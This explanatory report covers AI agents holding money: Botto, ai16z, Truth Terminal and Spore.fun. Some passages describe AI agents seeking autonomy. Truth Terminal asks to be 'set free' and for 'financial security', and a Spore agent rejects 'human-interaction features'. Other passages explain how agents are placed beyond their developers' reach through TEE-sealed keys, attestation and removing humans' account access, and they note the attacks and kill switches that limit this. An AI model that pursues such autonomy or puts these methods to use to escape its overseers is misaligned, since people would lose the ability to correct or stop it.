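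In May 2026 members approved a test that MannyBotto described in *BIP-96*. For one period, the software makes its own pick each week from the 20 pictures with the most votes and publishes its reasons. The DAO still sells the members' choice, so the test does not affect income.

People make the decisions that involve money, contracts or machines. They choose which image models Botto uses and check the licenses. According to BottoDAO, new commercial terms on several large models would have brought censorship and legal risk, which delayed work on the art engine until the model builders relaxed the terms. People also approve budgets, arrange exhibitions, put up the screens and correct typos in the auction listings. For Art Basel Hong Kong in March 2026, they replaced the planned auctions with fixed prices.

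The software also depends on a few people to keep it running. BottoDAO's *Townhall #065* describes a technical audit in 2026 and a plan to reduce that dependence. The team wants to move Botto off Amazon's servers and into software containers that could eventually run on decentralized networks.

An earlier BottoDAO proposal would have put 5 percent of revenue into a "Botto Autonomy Wallet", with human signers at first and an AI agent later. According to MannyBotto's *BIP-78 v2*, the version members passed in 2025 sent that 5 percent to the trading pool instead, so the software did not get its own budget.

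An outside critique by INCA, a DAO research group, describes Botto's weekly vote as unpaid labor that trains the program while wealthy holders and insiders make the important decisions. It also argues that whoever runs the servers can override the token holders, which fits what BottoDAO reports about its own infrastructure. "Unpaid" is an exaggeration, since voters received 138.3 ether in 2025. But that averages only about $80 for each of the roughly 5,000 active members, and large holders will have received much more.

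### Who benefits from Botto's savings

Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that he hoped Botto could become "a truly immortal artist". For that, it would need enough income or savings to cover its costs indefinitely.

Botto's 2025 revenue was 644.7 ether. Voters received 138.3 ether and another 113.25 went into the trading pool. That left at most 393 ether for the treasury before marketplace fees, or about $1.1 million at the year's average price. The DAO was spending about $1 million a year, so even with the sale of *Err Hold*, its share of sales probably did little more than cover its costs. The ether in the trading pool was a kind of saving, but its purpose was to make BOTTO easier to trade.

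Most of BottoDAO's spending goes to people. Its 2024–2025 budget allowed $94,950 and 100,000 BOTTO a month for contributors, $15,000 a month for software and infrastructure, and $10,000 a month for marketing and travel. Actual infrastructure costs had averaged only about $7,500 a month.

In fall 2025 Botto's treasury held about 610 ether, then worth $2.8 million. A BottoDAO proposal to invest it forecast a yield of about $104,000 a year, enough to pay for the computers and software but only about a tenth of total spending. Without any staff, Botto might have been able to cover its costs from the yield.

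By spring 2026 that was no longer realistic. The Hong Kong fair brought in about $96,000, according to BottoDAO's *Townhall #062*, although the organizers had offered 20 pieces for at least $12,000 each, or at least $240,000 in all. The team cut spending by about half, to between $40,000 and $45,000 a month, and BottoDAO's *Townhall #063* estimates that the treasury would last about 24 months. If that estimate leaves out new sales, the treasury had about $1 million left. Much of the decline probably came from ether, which had lost more than half its value since the fall. At a yield of 3.8 percent, Botto would need over $12 million to pay for even this smaller team forever.

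Members have also tried to protect prices. In March 2026 they set a minimum bid of 1 ether for the weekly auction, with 51.2 percent of the vote in favor. MannyBotto had proposed the rule in *BIP-93* because the market was slow. Unsold pictures stay in the treasury, where they may gain value but cannot be used to pay salaries. According to BottoDAO's *Townhall #066*, the project's co-lead, Simon Hudson, has since argued for producing work every two weeks instead of every week, and for funding new experiments through commissions, grants and patrons.

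Botto works mainly for its members and contributors. Members still take half of the auction proceeds, most of the rest has gone to human staff, and a vote could change the division again. There is some reason to think of the treasury as Botto's own money, because members gave up the rule that everything be spent on their token, and the DAO plans to endow a minimal version of Botto that could keep running. But people control the money and benefit from it. Of the three features of ownership, only legal title is in doubt, because INCA describes the DAO as an unincorporated association.

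### ai16z's plan for an AI investor

Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, named ai16z after Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z. "AI Marc", an AI version of the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, was to manage the fund. Walters wrote in the ai16z announcement that the "stated goal" was "to beat the real Marc at his own game", but the "real goal" was to give everyone autonomous systems that their communities could trust.

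Members would pitch investments to the agent, AI Marc, on the chat service Discord. It would then calculate how much money it would have made by following each member's advice, as The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* explains. Good tips would increase its trust in a member, and bad ones would reduce it. The number of tokens a member held would also count.

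Suppose two members hold the same number of tokens. One has made five recommendations that would have gained 40 percent, while the other's would have lost half the money. If they now suggest different investments, the agent should give more weight to the first member's suggestion. A member with many tokens but a poor record would have less influence than under ordinary token voting.

The method has weaknesses, though. A few successful tips in a rising market may only be luck. A member could also recommend a token they already owned. If the fund then bought it, the purchase could push up the price, which would earn the member a profit and make the tip look better than it was.

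### How much the agent did

Walters raised the money through daos.fun, a website for starting investment funds on the Solana blockchain. Anyone could open a fund there and spend up to a week collecting SOL, Solana's currency, from the public at a single price. blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun* notes that the fund's creator then took control of the money. So even if AI Marc recommended every investment, people controlled the fund when it opened.

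The project's early statements described autonomous trading as a future feature. A message on its Discord server, quoted by ForkLog, promised that AI Marc would be able to trade on its own "in the near future". On November 1, ElizaOS (2024) still listed the trust system among its planned milestones. Another goal was to run the agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and secrets inside. Until then, whoever ran the agent could presumably change its instructions or read its keys.

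In April 2026, investors alleged in a lawsuit that the supposedly autonomous investing had been manual all along, according to Coinlive. ElizaOS (2026) reports that a developer who uses the name Odilitime called the case meritless and said the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised. Code can show that the software existed, but not who chose the fund's investments. It is unclear how many trades, if any, the agent made without a person's approval.

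### From a fund to free software

On October 27, 2024, three days after ai16z opened, Andreessen shared its picture online and joked that he had the same T-shirt. The token rose more than 2,000 percent in ten hours and reached a market value of $96.6 million. The fund had about $1 million in assets, according to ChainCatcher's *The AI-driven venture capital fund ai16z*, so buyers were paying about $97 for each dollar in the fund. Most of those assets were tokens tied to Degen Spartan AI, another agent from the same team. If people lost interest in the team's projects, the fund's main investment and its own token would both lose value.

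The price kept rising anyway, to about $2.47 per token on January 2, 2025. The fund would have had to multiply its October holdings by 2,500 to match the tokens' peak market value of about $2.5 billion.

That month, the project changed its name to ElizaOS after Andreessen Horowitz objected to the old one. Its focus moved from the fund to Eliza, its open-source framework for building and managing AI agents. Developers can use Eliza to make agents that post and reply on social media, and can add plug-ins for other tasks. Other projects adopted it, including Spore.fun, where agents "bred".

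Anyone can use the open-source framework without buying the token, so more users do not necessarily mean more income for token holders. The project later replaced the AI16Z token with ELIZAOS, and investors allege in their lawsuit that this exchange diluted existing holders.

Gorka Pikabea, an investor in Spain, filed the suit in federal court in New York on April 20, 2026. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* lists Walters, his company Eliza Labs and the DAO among the defendants. The complaint also accuses them of falsely implying ties to Andreessen Horowitz and diverting money to insiders, according to Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud*.

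Walters settled by giving a group of holders the remaining treasury and other available funds. He called their claim "ridiculous" and said the project could not afford to fight it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. The project's foundation is closing, and Walters has ruled out buybacks or another token.

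By then, the token's total market value had fallen to about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. Walters said that he held none of the tokens but owned the project's intellectual property, and he plans to keep developing the framework. Even with an AI agent involved, the token holders had people to sue, and those people could hand over the treasury.

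### Art buyers and token buyers

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. When someone buys a token on an exchange, the money goes to the seller, not the project, so traders could push ai16z's market value into the billions without adding a dollar to the fund. Memecoins are tokens that give no claim on income and whose price depends on attention. In November 2024, Alea Research's *Silicon Valley Meets Solana* recommended ai16z's token as a bet on "agentic memes", the excitement around AI agents and memecoins, though this bet had little to do with the fund's investments.

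By contrast, when collectors buy a picture from Botto, much of the money goes to its treasury. Some buyers may hope to resell at a profit, but they have bought a product, and Botto does not have to refund them or share its future income with them.

Botto has also turned to investors for money, and members have approved sales of treasury tokens. In fall 2025, when BOTTO was trading at about 26 cents, the DAO planned to sell up to 6 million more tokens to partners at prices starting at $1. By March 2026 the token was below 6 cents, so the plan was unlikely to raise anything. Botto could still hold its weekly auctions because collectors pay in ether, whereas ai16z had no similar income when people stopped buying its token.

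## Truth Terminal: a chatbot that was given a fortune in tokens

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. Unlike Botto, which had to sell pictures to collectors, it sold nothing, but by January 2025 its wallet held tokens with a quoted value of about $43 million, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Strangers had sent most of the tokens, often hoping the bot would mention their coins. Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand designer who built the bot, controlled the wallet.

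### A grant from Marc Andreessen

In early 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, to talk to each other endlessly, and posted the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, they invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web. Ayrey then tried to make a copy of himself by taking Llama 70B, a model anyone can download, and training it further on his own chats with Claude. According to Blake Dodge (2025) in the newsletter Pirate Wires, a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The resulting bot was much cruder than Ayrey had intended, and it kept returning to the goatse religion.

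He gave it an X account in mid-2024, and Andreessen was among its first few dozen followers. In July the bot posted that it and Andreessen were discussing whether he might buy it and set it free. Andreessen offered a grant instead. According to Ettinger's article in the Daily Dot, the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. On July 9 Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, worth just over $50,000. Whoever controlled the receiving wallet then moved most of it through a series of other wallets, so it is hard to tell how much went toward the bot's requests.

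### Who launched GOAT

Around October 10, 2024, someone created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token on the Solana blockchain. The name came from Truth Terminal's posts. *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* reports that all GOAT tokens together were worth about $4,000 at launch, and that traders who had bought some coaxed the bot into discussing the token. The bot soon endorsed it in a post. Two weeks after the launch, the tokens were worth $711 million, and their total value later reached $1.3 billion.

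The evidence suggests that someone other than the AI created the coin, although viral posts credited the AI. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had made it, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) credit "an anonymous developer" in *Truth Terminal*, a page for their podcast. The bot also could not sign transactions at the time, so it would have needed a person's help to launch a token. The developer's name is still unknown, so a link to Ayrey cannot be ruled out, though nobody has produced evidence of one.

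Some of the confusion probably arose because the bot had pitched its own token to Andreessen in July. Under that plan, only people who had interacted with the bot enough could buy the token, whereas anyone could buy GOAT. According to Fortune (2024), an unidentified person on Pump.fun also created Fartcoin, another token based on a chatbot's idea.

### Who chose the posts and who held the key

Ayrey said in October 2024 that the bot had written all its posts and that he managed its wallet, as ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports. He had the password to the X account but said he did not write posts there and had deleted only two. In an interview with a research group, CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described a larger role, in which he selected among several possible continuations, or "branches", that the model produced. He also told Pirate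 Wires that he did not let it post some things. These statements are compatible if the model wrote the words and Ayrey helped decide which ones the public saw.

He could also change what the model responded to. After GOAT took off, he complained that all of its branches were promoting coins, and he eventually built a filter that reduced its contact with crypto traders. He could have used the same access to make it promote more coins, or one in particular. He said he would not trade on what he knew about the bot, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*. But traders had given him personally 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $875,000 at the October 24 price before he gave some away, so he stood to gain from the bot's endorsements even if he never touched its wallet.

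On October 23 the bot posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet, and asked for help setting one up. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to provide one that the bot would control. The bot replied by asking what species "Russell" was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and the price of a token called RUSSELL rose soon afterwards, Unchained reports. The bot's question could move a token's price even though the bot could not spend any of the money in its wallet.

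### The wallet from October 2024

The bot posted a Solana address on October 12, after an X user prompted it to. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the crypto-tracking company Arkham, counted 1.93 million GOAT there three days later. Promoters of other coins then sent their own tokens to the address. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that the wallet soon held more than 300 kinds of token and served as advertising, because anyone who looked it up would see the coins' names.

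The most important gift was 20 million Fartcoin, 2 percent of the supply, worth about $40,000 when it arrived in October. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* calls this an "investment", but the bot paid nothing for it.

| Date | Quoted value of wallet | Main contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | $656,000 | GOAT, $635,000 | Arkham |
| October 16, 2024 | just under $500,000 | mostly GOAT | Ettinger |
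| October 24, 2024 | about $9.4 million | GOAT, $1.4 million; other memecoins, $8 million | Unchained |
| About December 2024 | over $40 million | Fartcoin, $25 million | CoinGape |
| January 23, 2025 | $43 million | BORI, over $25 million; Fartcoin, $7.4 million | Vasileva |

One much higher figure is almost certainly a mistake. In November 2024, Blockworks' *Solana AI projects surge despite Trump stealing headlines* valued the wallet at "almost half a billion" dollars and attributed this to the rise of GOAT. All GOAT tokens together were worth $1.1 billion at the time, and the 1.93 million that Arkham had counted would have been worth about $2 million.

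There does not seem to be a reliable 2026 total for the value of Truth Terminal's tokens. Memecoins have lost 81 percent of their value since January 2025, according to Blockworks' research arm. If Truth Terminal's tokens had fallen by the same proportion, $43 million would have become about $8 million, but many of the smaller coins may have no buyers left.

### Why $43 million in tokens is not $43 million

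Tracking sites value every token in a wallet at its latest price. That price may come from a very small trade, and a large sale would push it down.

Suppose a memecoin has 1 billion tokens and last traded at $1, so its market value is $1 billion. A chatbot's wallet holds 20 million of the tokens, or $20 million at the last price. People trade the coin in a pool that contains 5 million tokens and $5 million. The pool's program sets the price so that, ignoring fees, each trade leaves the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars unchanged.

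If the wallet sells all 20 million tokens, the pool will contain 25 million. To keep the product the same, the pool must end up with $1 million, so it pays out $4 million, a fifth of the tokens' quoted value. The price falls to 4 cents, and the coin's market value drops from $1 billion to $40 million. However many tokens the wallet sold, it could never get more than the $5 million in the pool. New buyers might step in as the price fell, but other holders might also rush to sell.

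Donated tokens can exaggerate a fortune even more. A promoter can create a billion tokens for almost nothing, send half to a famous wallet and sell a single token to a friend for a cent. At that price, the wallet appears to be $5 million richer. Something similar happened with a token called SCOOP. Fans found an outline for it in the Infinite Backrooms logs, someone launched it, and the bot received the large share that the outline had specified. Its SCOOP was worth over $7 million early one morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

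The problem persists. In September 2026, a memecoin launched by Hunter Biden, the former president's son, was briefly valued at $110 billion and lost more than 99 percent of that within an hour, according to *Hunter Biden’s Crypto Memecoin Launch Went Even Worse Than Predicted* (Torpey, 2026).

More than half of Truth Terminal's January 2025 total came from a single donated token, BORI. Vasileva notes that the wallet's roughly 500 kinds of token could not easily be sold without effectively killing the projects behind them.

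### The Fartcoin sale

Fartcoin was easier to sell because it had many buyers. On January 21, 2025, Ayrey sold 15 million of the bot's Fartcoin in a private deal to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would disturb the market. About 5.1 million tokens remained, worth $7.4 million at $1.45 each.

At that price, the tokens he sold were worth about $22 million, though BeInCrypto puts the sale at $25 million. The buyer may have paid less than either figure, since someone who takes so many tokens at once and promises to hold them would normally expect a discount. Although he didn't sell on the open market, Fartcoin's price fell 13 percent in a day, and some holders felt betrayed by the bot's human operator.

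Still, this was probably a lot of real money. Even at half the market price, the bot's wallet would have received about $11 million for tokens worth around $30,000 when they arrived. It got this return by holding a gift that became fashionable, which was lucky and is hard to repeat.

### Where the money went

Ayrey used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. On the day the news came out, a large trader swapped about 902,000 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). Many people suspected that the trader was acting for Truth Terminal. The amounts support this, since the purchase and the 1.93 million GOAT from October add up to 5 million, or 0.5 percent of the supply, which is the share Vasileva gives for the bot.

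Like any memecoin, GOAT produces no income. Much of the attention that supports its price comes from Truth Terminal, so the purchase made the wallet's value more dependent on the bot's fame. Ayrey said he was looking into some kind of reward scheme for long-term holders, but rewards paid in GOAT would bring in no outside money.

The rest was meant to pay for work on the bot. Ayrey said there was enough to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the processors that AI models run on. He does not appear to have published the amounts or the bot's running costs. A model the size of Llama 70B needs only a few GPUs, so even a small part of the Fartcoin money would probably keep it online for years.

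None of this spending is known to have produced further income. Better hardware and training might have made the bot's posts more popular and attracted more gifts, but Ayrey's filter made this less likely because it kept the bot away from the people who sent gifts. Ayrey also runs a research lab, Upward Spiral, which plans to help customers train AI models on "pro-social" material. Putting the bot's money into the lab in return for a share of its revenue would have been a productive investment, but there is no sign that this happened.

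### A foundation as guardian

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that he had set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), the foundation is meant to protect Truth Terminal from outside interference and help it pursue its current goals. A council of people would act for the bot, and a finance committee had already discussed the FARTCOIN sale with Ayrey. He compared the arrangement to a guardianship or conservatorship and called it temporary, with the aim of eventually making the bot an autonomous entity. He also planned to donate his own GOAT.

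Tax was another reason for the foundation. If the tokens counted as Ayrey's income, he might owe tax on their quoted value, which could be more than he could sell them for. His lawyers looked for a way to assign them to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an enormous tax bill.

It is unclear whether the foundation was still operating in 2026, and it does not seem to have published accounts. If it took over the wallet as planned, the tokens have a legal owner, and people control them. There may be no human entitled to the gains, since nobody has described any shareholders or named beneficiaries. The council could still pay salaries and grants, so people could benefit from the money without having a claim to it.

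Truth Terminal's behavior is a good argument for giving it a guardian. Ayrey told CIP that the bot talks like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler". It once promoted a token because a user had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave, and it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. Locking the wallet's key inside sealed hardware could prove that no person controlled the wallet, but a stranger might then have talked the bot into emptying it.

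### Wealth, performance or speculation

Arkham called Truth Terminal a candidate for "the first AI millionaire" and expected such agents to eventually hire freelancers and pay for their own servers. The model's posts did attract the audience and the grant, and Ayrey, who described himself as "not a crypto person at all", seems to have been surprised by what followed. Ettinger connects the story to a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, to test whether an AI can make a million dollars. But a skeptic quoted in the same article pointed out that the money came from free memecoins, not from trading with Andreessen's $50,000. The bot did not plan the launch of GOAT, choose what to hold or negotiate the sale.

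Others saw Truth Terminal as a performance run by a person. The newsletter amistrongeryet described Ayrey as a performance artist, and Protos argued that Andreessen knew he was funding a human and played along. This view fits the fact that Ayrey could edit the bot's code, choose among its outputs and shut it down, though he did not necessarily script everything. His complaint about coin promotion suggests that traders had partly taken control of the performance.

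Those traders supplied nearly all the money. They gave tokens to the wallet as cheap advertising and bought whatever the bot mentioned, hoping to sell at a higher price. Within two weeks of GOAT's launch, the crypto exchange Binance let people bet on its price with up to 75 times their own money, so a move of little more than 1 percent against a trader could wipe out their stake. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* says that "Memecoins turn attention into money," but for Truth Terminal that worked only while traders expected someone else to pay more.

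## Spore.fun: agents that had to earn money to reproduce

Truth Terminal's followers had to trust Andy Ayrey, who held the bot's passwords and wallet key. In October 2024 a group of programmers released a chatbot called tee_hee_he, whose passwords and key they could not read. Spore.fun, which opened two months later, gave AI agents the same kind of protection and made them compete. Each agent issued a memecoin and had to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin became valuable enough, the agent could create "children"; otherwise it shut down. The first agent had 13 descendants, and none of them was still running in May 2025.

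### How an agent can keep a key from its developer

ai16z's team hoped to run its AI investor in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory used by the program inside, so someone with access to the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data.

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent and give up control of its money. The developer publishes the agent's code, and a data center loads it into a TEE. The program then generates a random private key, works out the matching address and publishes only the address. The key stays inside the sealed area, so the developer never sees it.

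To let outsiders check this, the processor issues a "remote attestation", a certificate whose signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. It contains the agent's address and a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone can calculate the hash of the published code and compare it with the one in the certificate. If they match, the published program controls the address, and the developer has not secretly added a line that sends the money elsewhere.

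Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. People who rely on an agent's wallet no longer have to trust the developer's promises, but they still have to trust others:

- The chip maker vouches for the certificates. If it misused its signing keys, or a government forced it to hand them over, someone could certify a fake.
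- The host, which runs the machine, can switch it off and must keep intruders away from it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat current TEEs, an attack that Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats as outside the scope of its protection.
- The author of the code decides what the program does with the key. The certificate proves which code is running, but somebody still has to read that code to find out whether it is honest and free of mistakes.

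The attack also worked on applications that use software from Phala, a company that rents out TEE servers and later hosted Spore.fun. Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation alone does not prove where a program is running. The software around a TEE can also have flaws. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes one in its cloud service that let an attacker change some customers' sealed machines and possibly read their secrets.

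*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that running an agent on several machines makes tampering easier to notice, because a single honest operator can see that the results differ. But each machine that holds the key is another place to steal it from. The author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. When someone asked whether people could trust a decentralized network of TEEs with a billion dollars, the author answered, "No, but I believe we can get there."

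Sole access to a key does not keep an agent running either. Allen and colleagues distinguish "intelligence autonomy", which many AI agents already have, from "execution autonomy", which an agent lacks if a system administrator can shut down its servers.

Replacing the TEE with cryptography still leaves the agent dependent on whoever runs its machine. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) derived a tiny neural network's weights from its private key, so that a test version of the Solana blockchain would reject any substitute network. The agent ran for 2.36 days, and the host had to resume it twice. Suzuki acknowledges that whoever runs the machine could halt or seize the agent.

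### The tee_hee_he experiment

The AI company Nous Research and programmers from the crypto research group Flashbots built tee_hee_he in response to the doubts about Truth Terminal. They started it on October 29, 2024.

Creating the wallet's key inside the TEE was simple. The X account was harder to secure, because people can usually recover an account through an email address or phone number. The team gave the program the login details for the X account and for an email account. The program made sure that the email account had no recovery options, then changed both passwords to ones it had generated. It also removed phone numbers and connected apps from the X account and logged everyone else out. It then produced an attestation that included the account's name, and began posting every 30 minutes.

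The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the TEE. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI models, and the team relied on OpenRouter to return the model's real answers. The bot also ran on a single machine, which the team could unplug.

The bot had sole control of its X account for only seven days after the launch. The program would then print the account's credentials in a log so that the team could take the account back or pass it to another AI. The project's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), require the transfer of control to be "technically irreversible" but also list the seven-day recovery period as a security feature.

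This was a sensible precaution for an untested bot, since before the release the team could stop a harmful series of posts only by unplugging the machine, but it made the transfer temporary. Nous Research mentions the release only for the account's credentials. If the wallet's key stayed sealed and the team then shut the machine down for good, any ether in it could be as unreachable as James Howells's bitcoin.

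Soon after the launch, a stranger created a memecoin called TEE, with no involvement from the bot or its developers. Phala reports that the coin's quoted value reached $45 million. The bot sold nothing, so it could hold money but had no way to earn it.

### The life cycle of a Spore agent

Marvin Tong, the founder of Phala, wanted agents that would cover their own costs. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Tong (2024) described a contest in which agents would compete, mutate and breed without human intervention, and hoped it would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The first of the project's "Ten Commandments", as 0xjs lists them, was "AI must be created only by AI." Others required each AI to create its own wealth and allowed only successful ones to reproduce.

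The agents ran on Eliza, the framework from the ai16z project, inside Phala's TEEs. Each of them was supposed to go through the same steps:

1. The agent launches a memecoin on Pump.fun, sets up its X login inside the TEE and starts posting to attract buyers.
2. It pays Phala for computing out of its own treasury.
3. If the coin's total quoted value reaches $500,000, the agent can reproduce. The program creates a wallet for the child, launches the child's coin and copies the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts.
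4. If the coin does not reach $500,000 within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts down and its remaining money goes back into the project.

The main study of the project says that money was supposed to go to a communal treasury, while *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) says it was supposed to go to the agent's parent. The latter paper also says that each successful agent had two children, and that holders of the parent's coin voted on what the children would be like. In both versions, the leftover money would pay for other agents instead of going back to investors, making the design close to a fund that owes its gains to nobody.

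As with Truth Terminal's tokens, the agent could not spend its coin's quoted value directly. To raise cash, it had to sell some of its own tokens, and each sale lowered the price that determined whether it could reproduce. An agent just under the threshold would have to choose between paying for its server and reproducing.

Money entered this system from coin buyers and left it as server rent, though Phala called it a "closed-loop economy". The rent went to Phala, the founder's company, which would gain customers if the agents multiplied. Tong did warn readers that the game was "not designed to make you rich".

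### Thirteen descendants

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is the main study of Spore.fun. Hu and Rong work on artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the behavior of living things in software. Earlier programs in the field, such as Tierra and Avida, let small pieces of code copy themselves and mutate in a closed world. These programs produced new forms for a while and then stopped. Hu and Rong wanted to see whether agents exposed to real markets and real people would keep changing.

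They collected 17,214 posts that the original Spore agent made on X between January and April 2025. Of these, 946 were original posts and the rest were replies. They also traced the agents' tokens and payments on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the project's core developers for an hour each.

Spore.fun opened to the public on December 25, 2024, and the original agent's coin, SPORE, launched a day later. Agents successfully carried out the basic steps of launching coins, posting, and creating children when their coins crossed the threshold. The first two children were Adam and Eve, and the family grew for one more generation before it began to shrink.

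| Generation | Agents | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| First (the original agent) | 1 | 2 |
| Second (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 0.67 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

A family like this can last only if each agent has, on average, at least one child, and from the third generation on the average was below one. When Hu and Rong finished their study, only the original agent was still running. On May 18, 2025, its wallet held $114,072, and SPORE had a total quoted value of $1.1 million.

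Adam and Eve started with identical settings, but every reply they received on X went into their memories and influenced later posts. When a developer suggested letting the community add traits to their children, Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its lineage, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' different memories and to chance in the language model, not to conscious choice.

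Tong then wrote separate rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would launch their coins without protection from hostile traders, in the hope of a few big successes. Eve's descendants would limit how much each person could invest and reserve fixed shares of the treasury for trading, running costs and payments to the parent. These payments resemble the share of profits that Mike Hearn's self-owning taxis would have sent to their "parents".

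The memories were also a weakness. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it too. An agent whose income depends on its public image can lose money this way even if nobody gains access to its wallet key.

### Why the line died out

The agents' first problem was "snipers", traders and bots that buy new coins the moment they appear. A parent's wallet is public, so snipers could see it preparing to launch a child's coin. On Pump.fun the price rises with each purchase, so the earliest buyers pay the least. A sniper might buy half the supply in the first second for $3,000, then sell it to later buyers for much more per token until the price collapses. The child is left with a worthless coin and little money to pay for its server.

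Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1". Since the original agent survived, they presumably mean the first attempts to launch children. The developers then patched the system to spread the parent's money over seven new coins and keep the one that snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers of the other six complained of a "pre-announced rug", a planned version of the common fraud in which a coin's creator abandons it. For the third generation, the developers wrote a longer procedure in which the agent would launch candidates at random times, drop any with suspicious early buying and announce a coin's address only once the buyers looked genuine.

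The second problem was that speculation faded. SPORE reached its highest price, about 8 cents, on January 1, 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*. At that price, all 1 billion tokens were worth about $81 million. By mid-May their total value had fallen by almost 99 percent. The threshold for reproduction stayed at $500,000, so a coin that would have reached it easily in January might have had no chance in April.

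The agents also depended on X to reach buyers. X allows each account 2,400 posts a day, restricts repetitive automated posting, and has banned "inauthentic" accounts since April 2025. The daily cap probably did little harm, since the original agent averaged only about 140 posts a day. But X could suspend an agent at any time, and an agent that cannot post has no way to attract buyers. X also requires users of its developer tools to have a verified phone number, which gives a human an official link to the account. The tee_hee_he team had removed phone numbers for that reason.

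Hu and Rong do not estimate how many agents each problem killed. Hype and snipers affected every launch, so their effects are hard to separate. The family was also small enough that one or two lucky coins could have added another generation.

The developers kept much of the power throughout. They rewrote the launch process at least twice, and Hu and Rong report that the developers had a "kill switch" that could shut down any agent, even if the TEE kept them from reading its key. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving "in the wild". Without the developers' patches, though, there might have been no third generation to study.

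### What happened to the original agent

The last surviving agent has not posted on X since January 2026, according to Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price*. In late November 2026, all SPORE tokens together were worth about $61,600, and the price per token was 99.92 percent below its peak. The price had hit a record low on November 21. More than 18,000 wallets still held the token, but CoinMarketCap recorded only about seven cents of trading in a day.

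Its value is now about an eighth of the $500,000 a child had to reach to survive. It is unclear what became of the $114,072. If the wallet held only SPORE, it would be worth about $6,400 today. Stablecoins would have kept their value, but the agent would have had to spend them on its server for as long as it ran.

### What the agents competed on

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates because of them. Spore.fun had a version of each. A child inherited its parent's settings with random changes, and a coin's price determined whether an agent could reproduce. Tong argued that an agent that makes money must have strong "DNA", so later generations should become more capable.

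A high token price shows that people want to buy the token, but that demand may be unrelated to the agent's abilities. Suppose one agent writes software for customers and earns $300 a month, more than it spends. Nobody talks about its coin, which has a total value of $50,000 after 14 days. A second agent posts jokes and has no customers, but the total value of its coin reaches $600,000 one afternoon before dropping to $20,000. Under Spore.fun's rules, the second agent reproduces and the profitable one shuts down.

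Even skill at attracting buyers may have mattered less than timing. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they existed. The two agents had hardly posted anything by then, so buyers were probably responding to the Spore.fun name and the craze for AI coins. If an agent's coin rises in price before the agent has done anything, its inherited settings cannot have caused the rise, so its children inherit nothing useful from its success.

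Hu and Rong give a more favorable account. They argue that real markets continually create new challenges, which closed programs like Tierra lacked, and that snipers and agents went through several rounds of attack and defense in a few months. This fairly describes how quickly the environment changed, but human programmers wrote the defenses; agents did not develop them through mutation. Coin holders also voted on the children's traits, which is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

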